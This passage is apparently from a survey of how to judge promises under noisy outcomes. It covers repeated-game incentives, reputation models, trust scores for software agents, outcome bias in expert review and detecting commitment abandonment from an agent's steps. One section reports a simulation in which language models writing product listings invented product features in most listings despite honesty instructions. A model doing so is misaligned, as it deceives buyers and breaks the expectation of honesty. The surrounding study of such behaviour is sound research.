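These switches fit the theory but don't establish what set off the price wars. A rival theory by Rotemberg and Saloner predicts that cartels come under most strain when demand is high, because a firm can then gain most by undercutting the others. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) used the same data to compare the two theories, and looked at what happened in the market before each price war. The results favoured Green and Porter's theory, though the evidence on particular triggers was not strong.

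Porter and Ellison disagree about how well the cartel worked. Porter estimated that a 1 percent rise in price reduced shipments by only 0.8 percent. A monopolist in such a market would earn more by raising its price and carrying less, so the cartel must have been charging well below the monopoly price even when its members cooperated. Ellison accounted for the tendency of unusually high demand to persist from one week to the next, and estimated a reduction of about 1.8 percent. By that estimate, the cooperative price was close to the monopoly price.

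Ellison also considered whether some railways had secretly cut their rates, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Price wars could follow the same pattern whether a cartel's members sometimes cheated or were only unlucky, so the pattern alone can't show that the railways didn't cheat.

### How often to check, and how patient the provider must be

Checking results more often can make cooperation harder, as Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. If partners could see one another's actions, dealing more frequently would have the same effect as being more patient. When they see only noisy results, greater patience always helps cooperation, but if they are already patient, shortening the time between decisions or between reports makes it harder.

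The harm from frequent checks depends on whether the informative events are good news or bad news. Bad news is an event that shirking makes more common, such as a server outage. If outages are four times as common when a technician neglects the server, an outage has a likelihood ratio of 4 whether the owner checks every day or every hour. By the formula above, the loss from penalising outages is a third of what the technician could gain by shirking, and this loss hardly changes with the frequency of checks.

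Good news is an event that shirking makes less likely. Suppose that a charity pays a fundraiser to write letters. Donations go straight to the charity, so the fundraiser doesn't see them. At least one arrives on 20 percent of days if the fundraiser works and on 5 percent if not. The charity can penalise only the absence of donations, and a single day without one is weak evidence of shirking, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If the fundraiser gains g by shirking for a day, and the charity penalises every day without a donation, penalties large enough to deter shirking would average about 5.3 times g per day even for a fundraiser who always works. Checking every hour would be worse, because an hour without a donation is hardly any evidence of shirking.

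Now suppose that the charity looks once a month and penalises the fundraiser only if 20 working days have passed without a donation. For a fundraiser who works every day, this happens in about one month in 87. Shirking for a single day makes it 1.19 times as likely, the same ratio as before, so the average loss from the penalty is again 5.3 times g, but now per month, or about 0.27 times g per day. Each penalty has to be about 460 times g, so if the fundraiser can lose only future work, the penalty is large enough only if they value that work at least this much.

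The delay helps only if the news is kept from the fundraiser too. If the charity reported each donation as it came in, the fundraiser could stop writing letters after the first donation, knowing that the month was safe. Faster reports can therefore harm a relationship even when nobody has to act on them.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general limit on what patience and evidence can achieve together. In any equilibrium,

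gain from shirking ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

If δ is the probability that there will be another task, δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of tasks still to come. The variance measures how much the provider's payoff changes over the relationship, for instance between working and being suspended. Without such changes it would have nothing to lose. Detectability measures how far shirking shifts the probabilities of the outcomes. In the running example it is

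0.05 × ((0.05 − 0.20)/0.05)² + 0.95 × ((0.95 − 0.80)/0.95)² = 0.47.

Detectability is only 0.002 for a slip from 0.95 to 0.94. Cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ. If it is much larger than 1 − δ, nearly every outcome that improves on uncooperative play is possible under further conditions, including that all the players see the same signals and that no signal is too rare.

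The operator's harshest response is to drop the provider for good after one failure. With the earnings given earlier, this deters outright neglect if the provider can expect at least 6.7 more tasks. The formula shows that no scheme with the same average payoffs could deter neglect with fewer than 4.75. Deterring the slip to 0.94 requires the provider to expect at least 33 more tasks, which is still far fewer than a statistical test would need to detect the slip.

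Checking more often does not overcome this limit. If the operator checks hourly instead of daily, each check provides proportionally less evidence. The provider's impatience from one check to the next shrinks in about the same proportion, so the ratio of evidence to impatience stays roughly the same.

Reviewing results in blocks is not always much better than setting incentives on each task. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare schemes where everyone sees the results at once with schemes where a principal keeps them private and can pool them in long reviews. When each player has a limited number of possible actions, the loss compared with full cooperation shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ) under both. Pooling can reduce the loss further by a factor of at most about √(−ln(1 − δ)), up to a constant. This factor is 2.1 when δ is 0.99 and only 3.0 when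 δ is 0.9999.

Pooling makes the evidence more accurate but also requires larger penalties, and for patient players these effects nearly cancel out. This result assumes that players can shift future benefits among themselves, so that one player's penalty is another's reward. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that earlier studies found large gains from withholding results when a penalty can only destroy value, as in a price war. The operator should therefore pool outcomes if suspension is her only penalty, but she has much less reason to if she can make up for a provider's failures by asking it for better terms later.

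### Excuses that nobody checks

A good-faith provider may also set a task aside for something more important, and often only the provider knows how important it is. If the operator accepted every such excuse, she would hear them often. If she accepted none, the provider would sometimes deliver an analysis by giving up something worth far more than the analysis is to her.

*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies a closely related problem. In each period, a principal can give an agent a unit of some good, such as a nurse's time. The agent always wants the unit, but it is worth its cost only when the agent's need is high. Only the agent knows its need, nobody can ever check it, and the two can't use payments. The best solution is to give the agent a budget of units that it can claim with "no questions asked". Each claim reduces the budget, so claiming a unit today leaves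 the agent with fewer to claim later.

For the operator, the units are excused tasks. Suppose that an excuse saves the provider $100 on a busy day and $20 on an ordinary day, and costs the operator $60. One day in five is busy, at random, and the provider's discount factor is 0.95. The operator should excuse it on busy days only. She can keep a balance that represents the total value to the provider of its present and future excuses, and update it as follows:

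- After an excuse, the new balance is (old balance − 36)/0.95.
- After a delivery, the new balance is (old balance − 16)/0.95.

The $36 is the average value of an excuse, 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $20. If the balance starts at $400, it drops to $383 after an excuse and rises to $404 after a delivery. The difference of about $21 on the next task is worth $20 today. On an ordinary day an excuse would save the provider the same $20, so it has no reason to claim one. On a busy day an excuse is worth claiming because it saves the provider $100 and loses it only $20.

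The balance tends to grow when it is above $400 and shrink when it is below, and under $320 it shrinks even when the provider delivers. Eventually it reaches either zero, where the operator never excuses the provider again, or $720, where she excuses it from every task. Guo and Hörner prove that the best scheme always ends in one of these two ways. Which one depends on luck, since a provider that happens to have many busy days early on will use up its balance without ever abusing it.

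A simpler rule is to count the favours each side has granted and refuse further favours when the difference gets too large. Guo and Hörner report that Möbius's rule works well for very patient players. But they also cite Hauser and Hopenhayn's finding that counting every favour equally can lose up to 30 percent of the possible gains.

A budget also makes the rest of the record easier to judge. The provider whose tool works 99 percent of the time sets aside about 4 percent of its tasks. If it has to claim those excuses in advance, the operator can hold it to a failure rate of 1 percent on the other tasks instead of 5 percent on all of them. An unexplained failure is then much stronger evidence of shirking. The advance notice also lets the operator prepare a backup on the days she needs one.

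Relationships between equals can work in a similar way. In Escobar and Llanes's model (*Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, 2015), a seemingly hostile act can signal that a player's private circumstances have changed. The other player forgives the act and adjusts, but keeps count and punishes when the number of such acts becomes suspiciously high.

### How people respond to accidental failures

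Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how much failure people forgive in practice. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner. In each round, a player could pay to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect and pay nothing. The chance of another round was always 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the noisiest version, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's resulting move, but not the partner's original choice.

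With this much noise, a player who never forgave would soon stop cooperating with almost anyone. Even if two people tried to cooperate in all eight rounds of a game, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one defection would appear. A single defection is seven times as probable from someone who always chooses to defect as from someone who always chooses to cooperate, and two in a row are 49 times as probable. Waiting for a second defection therefore takes one more round and gives much better evidence.

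Many participants did wait before retaliating. They cooperated considerably more when the benefits were large enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and in those versions the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving, and tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. Players' strategies varied a good deal, and some players always defected, but the cooperative strategies earned more in these versions.

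Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, kept the noise but showed players what their partners had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise. Most of the loss in the earlier games therefore came from not knowing which defections were accidents, rather than from the accidents themselves. Players also used simpler strategies that relied less on past rounds. They no longer needed to wait for a second defection, because they could see whether the first was intended.

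Most participants responded only to intentions, but some also took the result into account. When cooperation was very profitable, some forgave a partner who had tried to defect if the computer had changed the choice to cooperation. When it was less profitable, some defected after a partner's accidental defection, even though they could see that the partner had meant to cooperate.

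## Reputation, when good faith can look like bad faith

The schemes for repeated dealings treat every provider as willing to shirk whenever they would gain from it. But a recipient may think that some providers would keep their word even if it left them worse off, without knowing whether hers is one of them. Her belief about this is the provider's *reputation*, and she revises it after each outcome.

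### A provider that imitates a better one

The simplest model has two types of provider. A *bound* provider acts in good faith on every task, whatever it could gain by shirking. A *free* provider does whatever suits it best, which may include imitating a bound one. The recipient starts with some probability that the provider is bound and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, use a small game that fits the running example. Suppose that the provider serves a series of operators. Each needs one analysis, sees the results of all the earlier tasks, and decides whether to rely on the provider or prepare a backup. The payoffs are:

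| | Operator relies on the provider | Operator prepares a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Provider 2, operator 3 | Provider 0, operator 2 |
| Shirking | Provider 3, operator 0 | Provider 1, operator 1 |

The provider always gains 1 by shirking, and an operator relies on the provider only if she thinks good faith is more likely than not. In a one-off deal, a free provider therefore shirks, the operator prepares a backup, and each gets 1.

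If operators know that the provider is free, repeated dealings can raise its average payoff to at most 2 − 0.05/(0.95 − 0.80) = 1.67, however patient it is. The payoff can't reach 2 because operators have to respond even to failures caused only by bad luck.

A small doubt about the provider's type removes this limit. Fudenberg and Levine proved in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) that a free provider that is patient enough gets nearly 2, the payoff from publicly binding itself to good faith, in every equilibrium. This holds as long as there is some chance that the provider is bound and the outcomes statistically identify its policy.

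The provider earns this by imitating the bound type until operators expect good faith. Suppose operators start out 1 percent confident that the provider is bound, and expect a free provider to shirk every time. If the provider works in good faith, it takes about 49 tasks to raise their confidence to 50 percent. The provider loses 1 unit on each of those tasks, which matters little if it expects thousands more. If operators expect a free provider to shirk only some of the time, they learn more slowly, but they eventually stop expecting frequent shirking if the results keep matching good faith.

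### Why the reputation disappears

Cripps and colleagues proved that this effect is temporary. When outcomes are noisy, operators eventually learn that a free provider is free, with probability 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that operators remain unsure about a free provider for ever. Their belief that it is bound must settle at some level above zero, because beliefs updated by Bayes' rule can't swing back and forth indefinitely.
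2. Once their belief has settled, new outcomes no longer teach them anything. That is possible only if they expect a free provider to produce the same results as a bound one, and therefore to act in good faith.
3. Operators who expect good faith from both types will rely on the provider. A failure hardly affects their belief, since they put it down to bad luck.
4. The free provider can then gain 1 by shirking and lose almost nothing. It will shirk, so its results will differ from those of a bound provider, and the operators will learn from them after all.

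The argument depends on outcomes being noisy. If operators could see what the provider did, a single lapse would prove that it was free to break its commitment, and fear of revealing this could keep it faithful forever. When operators see only noisy outcomes, they need evidence from many lapses to prove the same thing.

Fudenberg and Levine's result still holds, because it concerns a provider's average payoff calculated at the start, with later payoffs counting for less. They fix the operators' initial belief that the provider is bound, then consider a provider patient enough to benefit from that belief. Cripps and colleagues instead fix the provider's patience and follow the belief over time. It eventually falls so low that rebuilding it is no longer worthwhile.

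Identifying a free provider from its record can take a long time. If it shirks on one task in ten, its success rate is 0.935 instead of 0.95. Even operators who knew this rate would need about 2,100 tasks to lower their belief that it was bound from 50 percent to 1 percent. They would then have learned only its type and still couldn't tell which of its failures came from shirking.

A provider may still act in good faith after losing its reputation. Cripps and colleagues show that behaviour eventually settles into an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the provider is free. That equilibrium may involve shirking and backups on every task, or operators may penalise failures, in which case the limit of 1.67 applies again. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends the result to cases where the provider can't observe what the recipient believes about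 it.

### Keeping the doubt alive

A reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing the recipient's uncertainty. Wolitzky's lecture slides *Reputation in Markets* (2024) describe a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm's type can change. A firm is either competent, and can choose to make an effort, or inept, and never does. In each period, a new firm may take over without customers noticing.

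Suppose that this chance is 1 percent and that half of the new firms are competent. Customers then can't be more than 99.5 percent sure that the firm is competent, however good its record. If an inept firm succeeds 80 percent of the time and customers expect a competent one to succeed 95 percent of the time, a failure lowers their belief by about two percentage points even when it starts at 99.5 percent. A competent firm therefore always has something to lose, and if effort is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which it always makes the effort.

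If the firm were never replaced, a long run of successes would make customers so sure of it that it could safely shirk, and in the equilibria Mailath and Samuelson consider, this means it makes no effort from the start. If a new firm took over every period, effort would also be pointless, because customers could learn nothing about tomorrow's firm from today's result.

A limited record can also keep operators uncertain. Suppose they see only the last 20 outcomes, begin with a 50 percent belief that the provider is bound, and expect an unbound one to shirk every time. Twenty successes raise their belief to 97 percent, but nineteen successes and one failure raise it only to 87 percent. A failure therefore always damages the provider's reputation, however many tasks it has completed. But the damage lasts for only 20 tasks, so the provider may still shirk when the gain is large.

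A record is much less useful if the provider can edit it. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) considers a provider that can easily erase its past actions from its record, though an honest type never does so. Once an opportunistic provider has built up a long enough good record, it can earn more from then on than a provider bound to its commitment. Yet Pei shows that if the opportunistic provider is sufficiently long-lived, its payoff from the whole relationship is close to the lowest the others could hold it to.

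### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example in which an honest person's concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic serves a series of customers who each come once. Every car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the customer and the wrong one costs her $200. If she stays away, she neither gains nor loses.

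An honest mechanic cares about each customer's gain or loss as if it were his own, while a crooked one replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic did on earlier cars, but not which repairs those cars needed.

If customers knew that the mechanic was honest, he would do the right repair every time and each customer would gain $100. Suppose instead there is a 1 percent chance that he is crooked and always replaces the engine. An honest mechanic who does the right repairs replaces half of the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is crooked, while a single tune-up proves that he isn't. A crooked mechanic costs a customer $50 on average, so she will refuse to hire him once the probability that he is crooked exceeds two-thirds. Seven engine replacements in a row raise that probability from 1 to 56 percent, and an eighth raises it to 72 percent.

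Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced the engines in his first seven cars because they needed it, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains $100 but never gets another customer. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses $200 but proves he isn't crooked, and then gains $100 from every later customer. The tune-up is better for him if he expects more than three later customers. In Wolitzky's notation, this corresponds to a discount factor above (u + w)/(2u + w), or 0.75, where u is the gain from the right repair and w is the loss from the wrong one.

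A patient mechanic would therefore do a tune-up on the eighth car whatever it needed. The eighth customer can work this out. A tune-up is wrong half the time and would cost her $50 on average, so she stays away even if she thinks the mechanic is probably honest. The seventh replacement is then enough to drive customers away, so the mechanic has the same reason to avoid replacing the seventh engine, and the seventh customer stays away too. The same goes for the sixth customer, the fifth, and so on back to the first, who refuses to hire a mechanic she is 99 percent sure is honest.

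This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved he isn't crooked. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the honest mechanic, but Ely and Välimäki show that his average gain still falls to zero as he becomes more patient. In Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, patience has the opposite effect.

### What drives the result

In *When is reputation bad?* (2008), Ely, Fudenberg and Levine worked out which features of the example matter. Customers must be able to stay away, and when they do, the mechanic can't show them anything new. Any conduct that would attract them must sometimes produce the result that looks bad. And the mechanic must be able to make that result less likely by acting in some other way, such as doing unnecessary tune-ups.

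The running example lacks the last feature. The provider can't reduce its failures below 5 percent by serving the operator worse, because a failure is what she wants to avoid. The danger arises when recipients judge a provider by something other than the promised result. If patients judge surgeons by raw death rates, for instance, a surgeon can protect a good record by refusing a risky operation that a patient needs.

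The mechanic could win back customers if he had a visible way to prove his honesty. Ely and colleagues add the option of giving customers money, which the crooked mechanic in their model never does. A single gift therefore shows that the mechanic isn't crooked, and customers return. The gift would be less convincing if a crooked mechanic could afford to copy it.

They also allow for a third type, a mechanic committed to doing the right repair whatever happens. With the figures above, customers who believe there is more than a one in three chance that a mechanic is of this type will hire him, regardless of what an uncommitted honest mechanic would do. A patient honest mechanic can then earn nearly $100 per customer. But if both committed types are rare, this result requires the good ones to outnumber the crooks by a ratio that grows without limit as both become rarer.

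Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run interests. A customer who owns many cars has a reason to hire the mechanic after a suspicious run, since she will benefit from what she learns. But repeated dealings don't remove every difficulty. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell study a principal who repeatedly chooses between a safe option and an agent of unknown quality. They find that the agent's reputational incentives can be extremely strong unless both sides settle on the least efficient behaviour.

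A recipient can also lose evidence by taking precautions. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an adviser who warns that a project is too difficult for the standard method. If the team uses that method anyway, a failure shows that the warning was right, but if it pays more for a method that always works, the success doesn't show whether the warning was needed. In the paper's equilibrium, the adviser sometimes withholds a project so that the next team loses its practical knowledge of the standard method and chooses the expensive one. Occasional separate assessments eventually end the protection this gives a poor adviser, though that can take a long time.

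### Trust scores for software agents

Designers of systems in which software agents deal with strangers often reduce a record to one number. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, calculate it from r successes and s failures as

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

This is the average success rate, according to Bayes' rule, for someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A provider with no record scores 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail also allow old outcomes to fade by multiplying both counts by a fixed factor before adding each new result. Here is how the score changes over ten tasks, with and without a factor of 0.9:

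| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Success | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Success | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Score with fading | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

If this provider promised 0.95, its record slightly favours good faith over shirking, despite the score of 0.83. One failure in ten tasks has a probability of 31.5 percent under good faith and 26.8 percent under shirking. The score is low mainly because it starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, which gives a rate of 0.95 or more a probability of only 5 percent. After these ten outcomes, that probability has doubled to 10 percent.

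Even a provider that never fails scores below 0.95 until its eighteenth task. With a fading factor of 0.9, it never reaches 0.95, because its score can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which adapts the system to negotiations between agents built on large language models, reports the same limit.

Comparing scores between providers can also mislead. Over a long record, a provider that promised a success rate of 0.60 and achieves it will score 0.60, while one that promised 0.95 but achieves only 0.85 will score 0.85. Only the first has kept its promise, although the second may be the better choice for the next task. A score estimates a success rate, so the recipient has to compare it with the promised ρ, allowing for the estimate's uncertainty.

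TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) designed for networks of self-interested agents, adds a measure of this uncertainty. It uses the same formula for trust and defines confidence as the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. For the ten outcomes above and a margin of 0.1, confidence is 67 percent. If confidence is below a set minimum, the agent asks others about their dealings with the provider and adds the successes and failures they report to its own counts.

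Teacy and colleagues point out that the combined record is as good as first-hand experience only if the provider treats everyone alike and the others report truthfully. A provider may work harder for customers it values more, and a competitor may exaggerate its failures. TRAVOS therefore discounts reports from sources whose past opinions proved inaccurate. Raters may also collude. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

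TRAVOS counts every unfulfilled contract as broken, so it treats an agent with a success rate of 0.5 as having broken half of its contracts. Under the probabilistic definition, that agent may have broken none if it promised only a 0.5 chance of success. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* gives partial credit for late or incomplete delivery, and its method accurately predicted how punctual US airlines would be in 2007 from their earlier records. These forecasts can help a passenger choose a flight, but they don't show whether bad weather or neglect caused the delays.

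Some recent systems use a cautious score. When the stakes are high, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the lower end of a 95 percent Wilson confidence interval. For nine successes in ten tasks, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. The lower end suits a recipient deciding whether to rely on an untested provider, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. A new provider would have to succeed on all of its first 73 tasks to raise the lower end to 0.95, and one that keeps a promise of exactly 0.95 has only a 2.4 percent chance of doing so. Before accusing a provider of shirking, the recipient should check whether the upper end is below ρ, and in this example 0.98 is not.

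### Noisy reputations in markets of AI agents

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where language models write product listings for competing merchants. Under pressure to win sales, the models made up product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, even when told to be honest. The platform can't check the products and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake.

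If the platform lowered a merchant's rating in proportion to complaints, honest merchants would suffer for those mistakes. Yang and colleagues instead ignore complaints up to an allowance set a little above the rate at which honest merchants receive them. The platform can estimate this rate from the merchants with the fewest complaints, if enough of them are nearly honest.

Yang and colleagues also make the penalty harsher for merchants with higher ratings, even though, by Bayes' rule, a complaint about a trusted merchant is more likely to be a mistake. They assume that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less carefully and so complain less often when misled. To keep lying equally unprofitable at every rating, they make the penalty for a given excess of complaints about 4.6 times as large at the top rating as at the bottom. They chose this figure from a model of buyers' behaviour and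 did not estimate it from data.

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem assumes a far-sighted provider that works out for itself how its conduct will affect its reputation. The models didn't respond to the penalty as such a provider would. They made far fewer false claims when a short note, sent after each fall in their rating, prompted them to reconsider why they might have lost sales. Describing the rating rule in advance did not have the same effect.

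A bad rating is also a weak deterrent if a provider can abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agent markets, notes that one owner can cheaply create and run many software identities. In the beta system, any provider whose score falls below 0.5 can improve it by starting again under a new name. Recipients can protect themselves by trusting newcomers less, but this penalizes honest newcomers for others' misconduct.

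Copying an AI agent can also make its record more informative. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) points out that an agent can do many jobs at once because its owner can replicate it. The thousands of tasks needed to detect a small shortfall might then take days instead of years. But the copies are likely to share the same weaknesses, so their failures may not be independent evidence.

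## Inspecting the decisions instead of the outcomes

A recipient who can examine how a provider makes its decisions does not have to infer the provider's conduct from results. Durfee and Singh suggest two ways to do this. The first is to have an unbiased expert step through the decisions and assess whether they were appropriate, as is already common in American medical disputes. The second is certification, in which a trusted body evaluates and approves an agent's way of making decisions.

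### What an inspector needs to know

To check whether a provider's policy reaches the promised ρ, an inspector needs the policy, a model of the environment, and the beliefs the provider held when it made the promise.

Suppose that the analysis in the running example takes two steps. In the first minute, the provider can check the operator's data for errors and try to repair any that it finds. In the second minute it runs the tool, which works only on data without errors. Four data sets in five arrive without errors, and three repairs in four succeed. If the provider checks and repairs, it delivers the analysis with probability

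0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95.

This equals the promised ρ, so the policy is in good faith. If the provider spends the first minute on other work, it delivers only when the data are free of errors. Its probability of success is then only 0.80, so it is shirking.

Another provider might check the data but drop the task whenever it finds errors, which also gives a 0.80 probability of completing the task. Its log would match a good-faith provider's on four tasks in five, so the inspector also needs to see the provider's instructions for situations that did not arise.

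The inspector must calculate from the moment of the promise, as with the robot at the gate. If the provider changed its policy after finding errors, the new policy needs only a 0.75 chance, which is what the old policy still had at that point.

Most real policies are too complicated to calculate by hand, but an inspector who has the policy and a model can simulate them. A computer might take minutes to run the 4,400 tasks that an operator would need 17 years to observe.

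The provider's beliefs matter because the model may be wrong. Suppose only 60 percent of data sets arrive without errors. Checking and repairing then succeeds with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. A provider that believed 80 percent arrived without errors still acted in good faith when it promised 0.95, but one that knew the true percentage did not. The inspector needs a record of what the provider believed when it made the promise, because the provider can later claim any belief that would excuse it.

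A certifier can examine the procedure that produces policies instead of examining each policy. Zhang and colleagues build their policies with mathematical programs that extend linear programming, a standard way to find the best solution under a set of constraints. The unknowns are how many times the provider is expected to take each action in each state. Since the provider can be in only one state at the deadline, the numbers for the promised states add up to the probability of success, and the promise becomes an added constraint that this sum be at least ρ. They proved that their methods produce only policies that keep the promise, so a certifier could check the planner once. The guarantee depends on the model and the prior that the planner receives.

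Durfee and Singh also consider simpler agents that choose from a library of ready-made plans. Such an agent could promise to carry out one plan from a given set. A certifier would have to rate that promise by the plan most likely to fail, because the agent is free to choose it.

### Expert reviewers who know the outcome

An expert who reviews a failed case usually knows that it failed. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested how much knowing the outcome affects judgments of the care. They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient, some temporarily and some permanently. For each case they wrote an otherwise identical twin in which a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They randomly divided the originals and twins into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists,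 who did not know the study's purpose, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

Because no file records everything, a permanent injury can itself be evidence of poor care. But the person who asked for the review already knows about the injury. If it has made her more suspicious of the provider, and it makes the reviewer more suspicious too, the same bad luck counts against the provider twice.

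Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome condemns 10 percent of good-faith providers and 70 percent of shirking ones. A condemnation then has a likelihood ratio of 7. If knowing about a failure makes the reviewer 30 percentage points more likely to condemn either kind, the figures become 40 and 100 percent, and the ratio drops to 2.5. The review is then weaker evidence than the failure itself, and an unlucky good-faith provider is four times as likely to be condemned as before.

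The bias also affects people whose job includes judging reasoning. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a June 2023 experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored the diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

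Training in investigation reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three fictitious hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied how badly the patient was hurt. Participants held staff slightly more responsible when the patient died, with an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.99 when there was little or no harm. They chose punitive recommendations 67 times after a death and 42 times after little or no harm. Among the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety, 10 chose a punitive recommendation after a death and 6 after little or no harm.

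An obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, tried this on a malpractice case that had already been settled. Four radiologists testifying for the plaintiff had identified three findings missing from the original radiologist's report on a scan: two fractures and a 1-millimetre widening of two joints in the spine. The lawsuit rested on the widening. Semelka and colleagues mixed the scan with five others, to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload, and gave all six to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit. None reported the widening. Nineteen reported one of the fractures, and none reported the other.

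The result suggests that a competent radiologist could easily have missed the widening, but it comes from a single scan. Lawyers had also hired the plaintiff's experts to support one side, so what they knew was not the only difference between them and the blinded readers. *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony* (Yee, 2010) reports that the readers believed they were taking part in a study of radiologists' performance. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who was not involved, called the proposal to replace expert witnesses with blinded panels "impractical and naive", because juries hear one expert from each side. Cost may be a smaller obstacle, since about a third of the readers said afterwards that $100 would be adequate payment for reading a case for a court.

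An operator could copy this design by sending the reviewer a mixture of successes and failures, with each file ending at the provider's last decision. If she sent only failures, the reviewer would know the outcome from the request. Reviews tend to start with only failures because people most want an investigation when the harm is worst. In the experiment by Lea and colleagues, the rated importance of investigating rose from 4.09 to 4.73 out of 5 as the outcome worsened from little or no harm to death.

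Blinding removes only the outcome's influence on the reviewer's judgment. It can't fill gaps in the file or show what the provider would have done in other circumstances.

### Detecting abandonment from a provider's steps

A recipient who can't see the policy may still be able to watch the provider's actions. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) presents a method for using those actions to detect whether the provider has abandoned the commitment. The observer knows the promised goal and the rules of the environment, and sees every action the provider takes.

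For each action, the method applies two tests:

1. It estimates how many steps remain to the goal before and after the action. An action that increases the estimate may be a detour.
2. It works out *landmarks*, which are facts that must hold at some point in every successful plan. To deliver a parcel by air, for example, the parcel must at some point be on the aircraft. The method then predicts which actions would help the provider reach or move on from nearby landmarks.

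The method flags an action only if the estimated distance to the goal has grown and the action is not among those predicted. The provider counts as having abandoned the commitment if the flagged share of its actions exceeds a tolerance the observer chooses, or if the goal has become unreachable.

Pereira and colleagues tested how well the method finds wasted steps in eight standard planning problems. Their accuracy measure, the F1 score, is high only if most flagged steps are wasted and most wasted steps get flagged. With one common way of estimating distances, the score ranged from 61 percent in a satellite-scheduling problem to 100 percent in a grid world. Combining the distance and landmark tests helped most in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the F1 score was 8 percent with the distance test alone, 3 percent with the landmark test alone, and 67 percent with both. They also tried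 the method on 30 abandonment problems and report that it detected abandonment in nearly all cases.

The verdict depends heavily on the tolerance. In one example, a truck is committed to delivering a box to a certain place, but drives to two other places before heading for the right one. With a tolerance of zero, the method classifies the commitment as abandoned, even though the truck is on its way to deliver the box. In another, two of an aircraft's nine actions are wasted flights. With a tolerance of 30 percent, the method classifies the aircraft as still committed.

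Zhang and colleagues object that the approach expects a committed agent to pursue only its commitment, when it may also need to work on other commitments and its own goals at the same time. The tolerance partly answers this objection by allowing some other work. However, the tolerance limits wasted steps within one task, while ρ limits the probability of failure. If a good-faith provider set a task aside for an urgent job, the method would correctly detect that it had stopped working towards the goal, but the recipient would be wrong to conclude that it had shirked.

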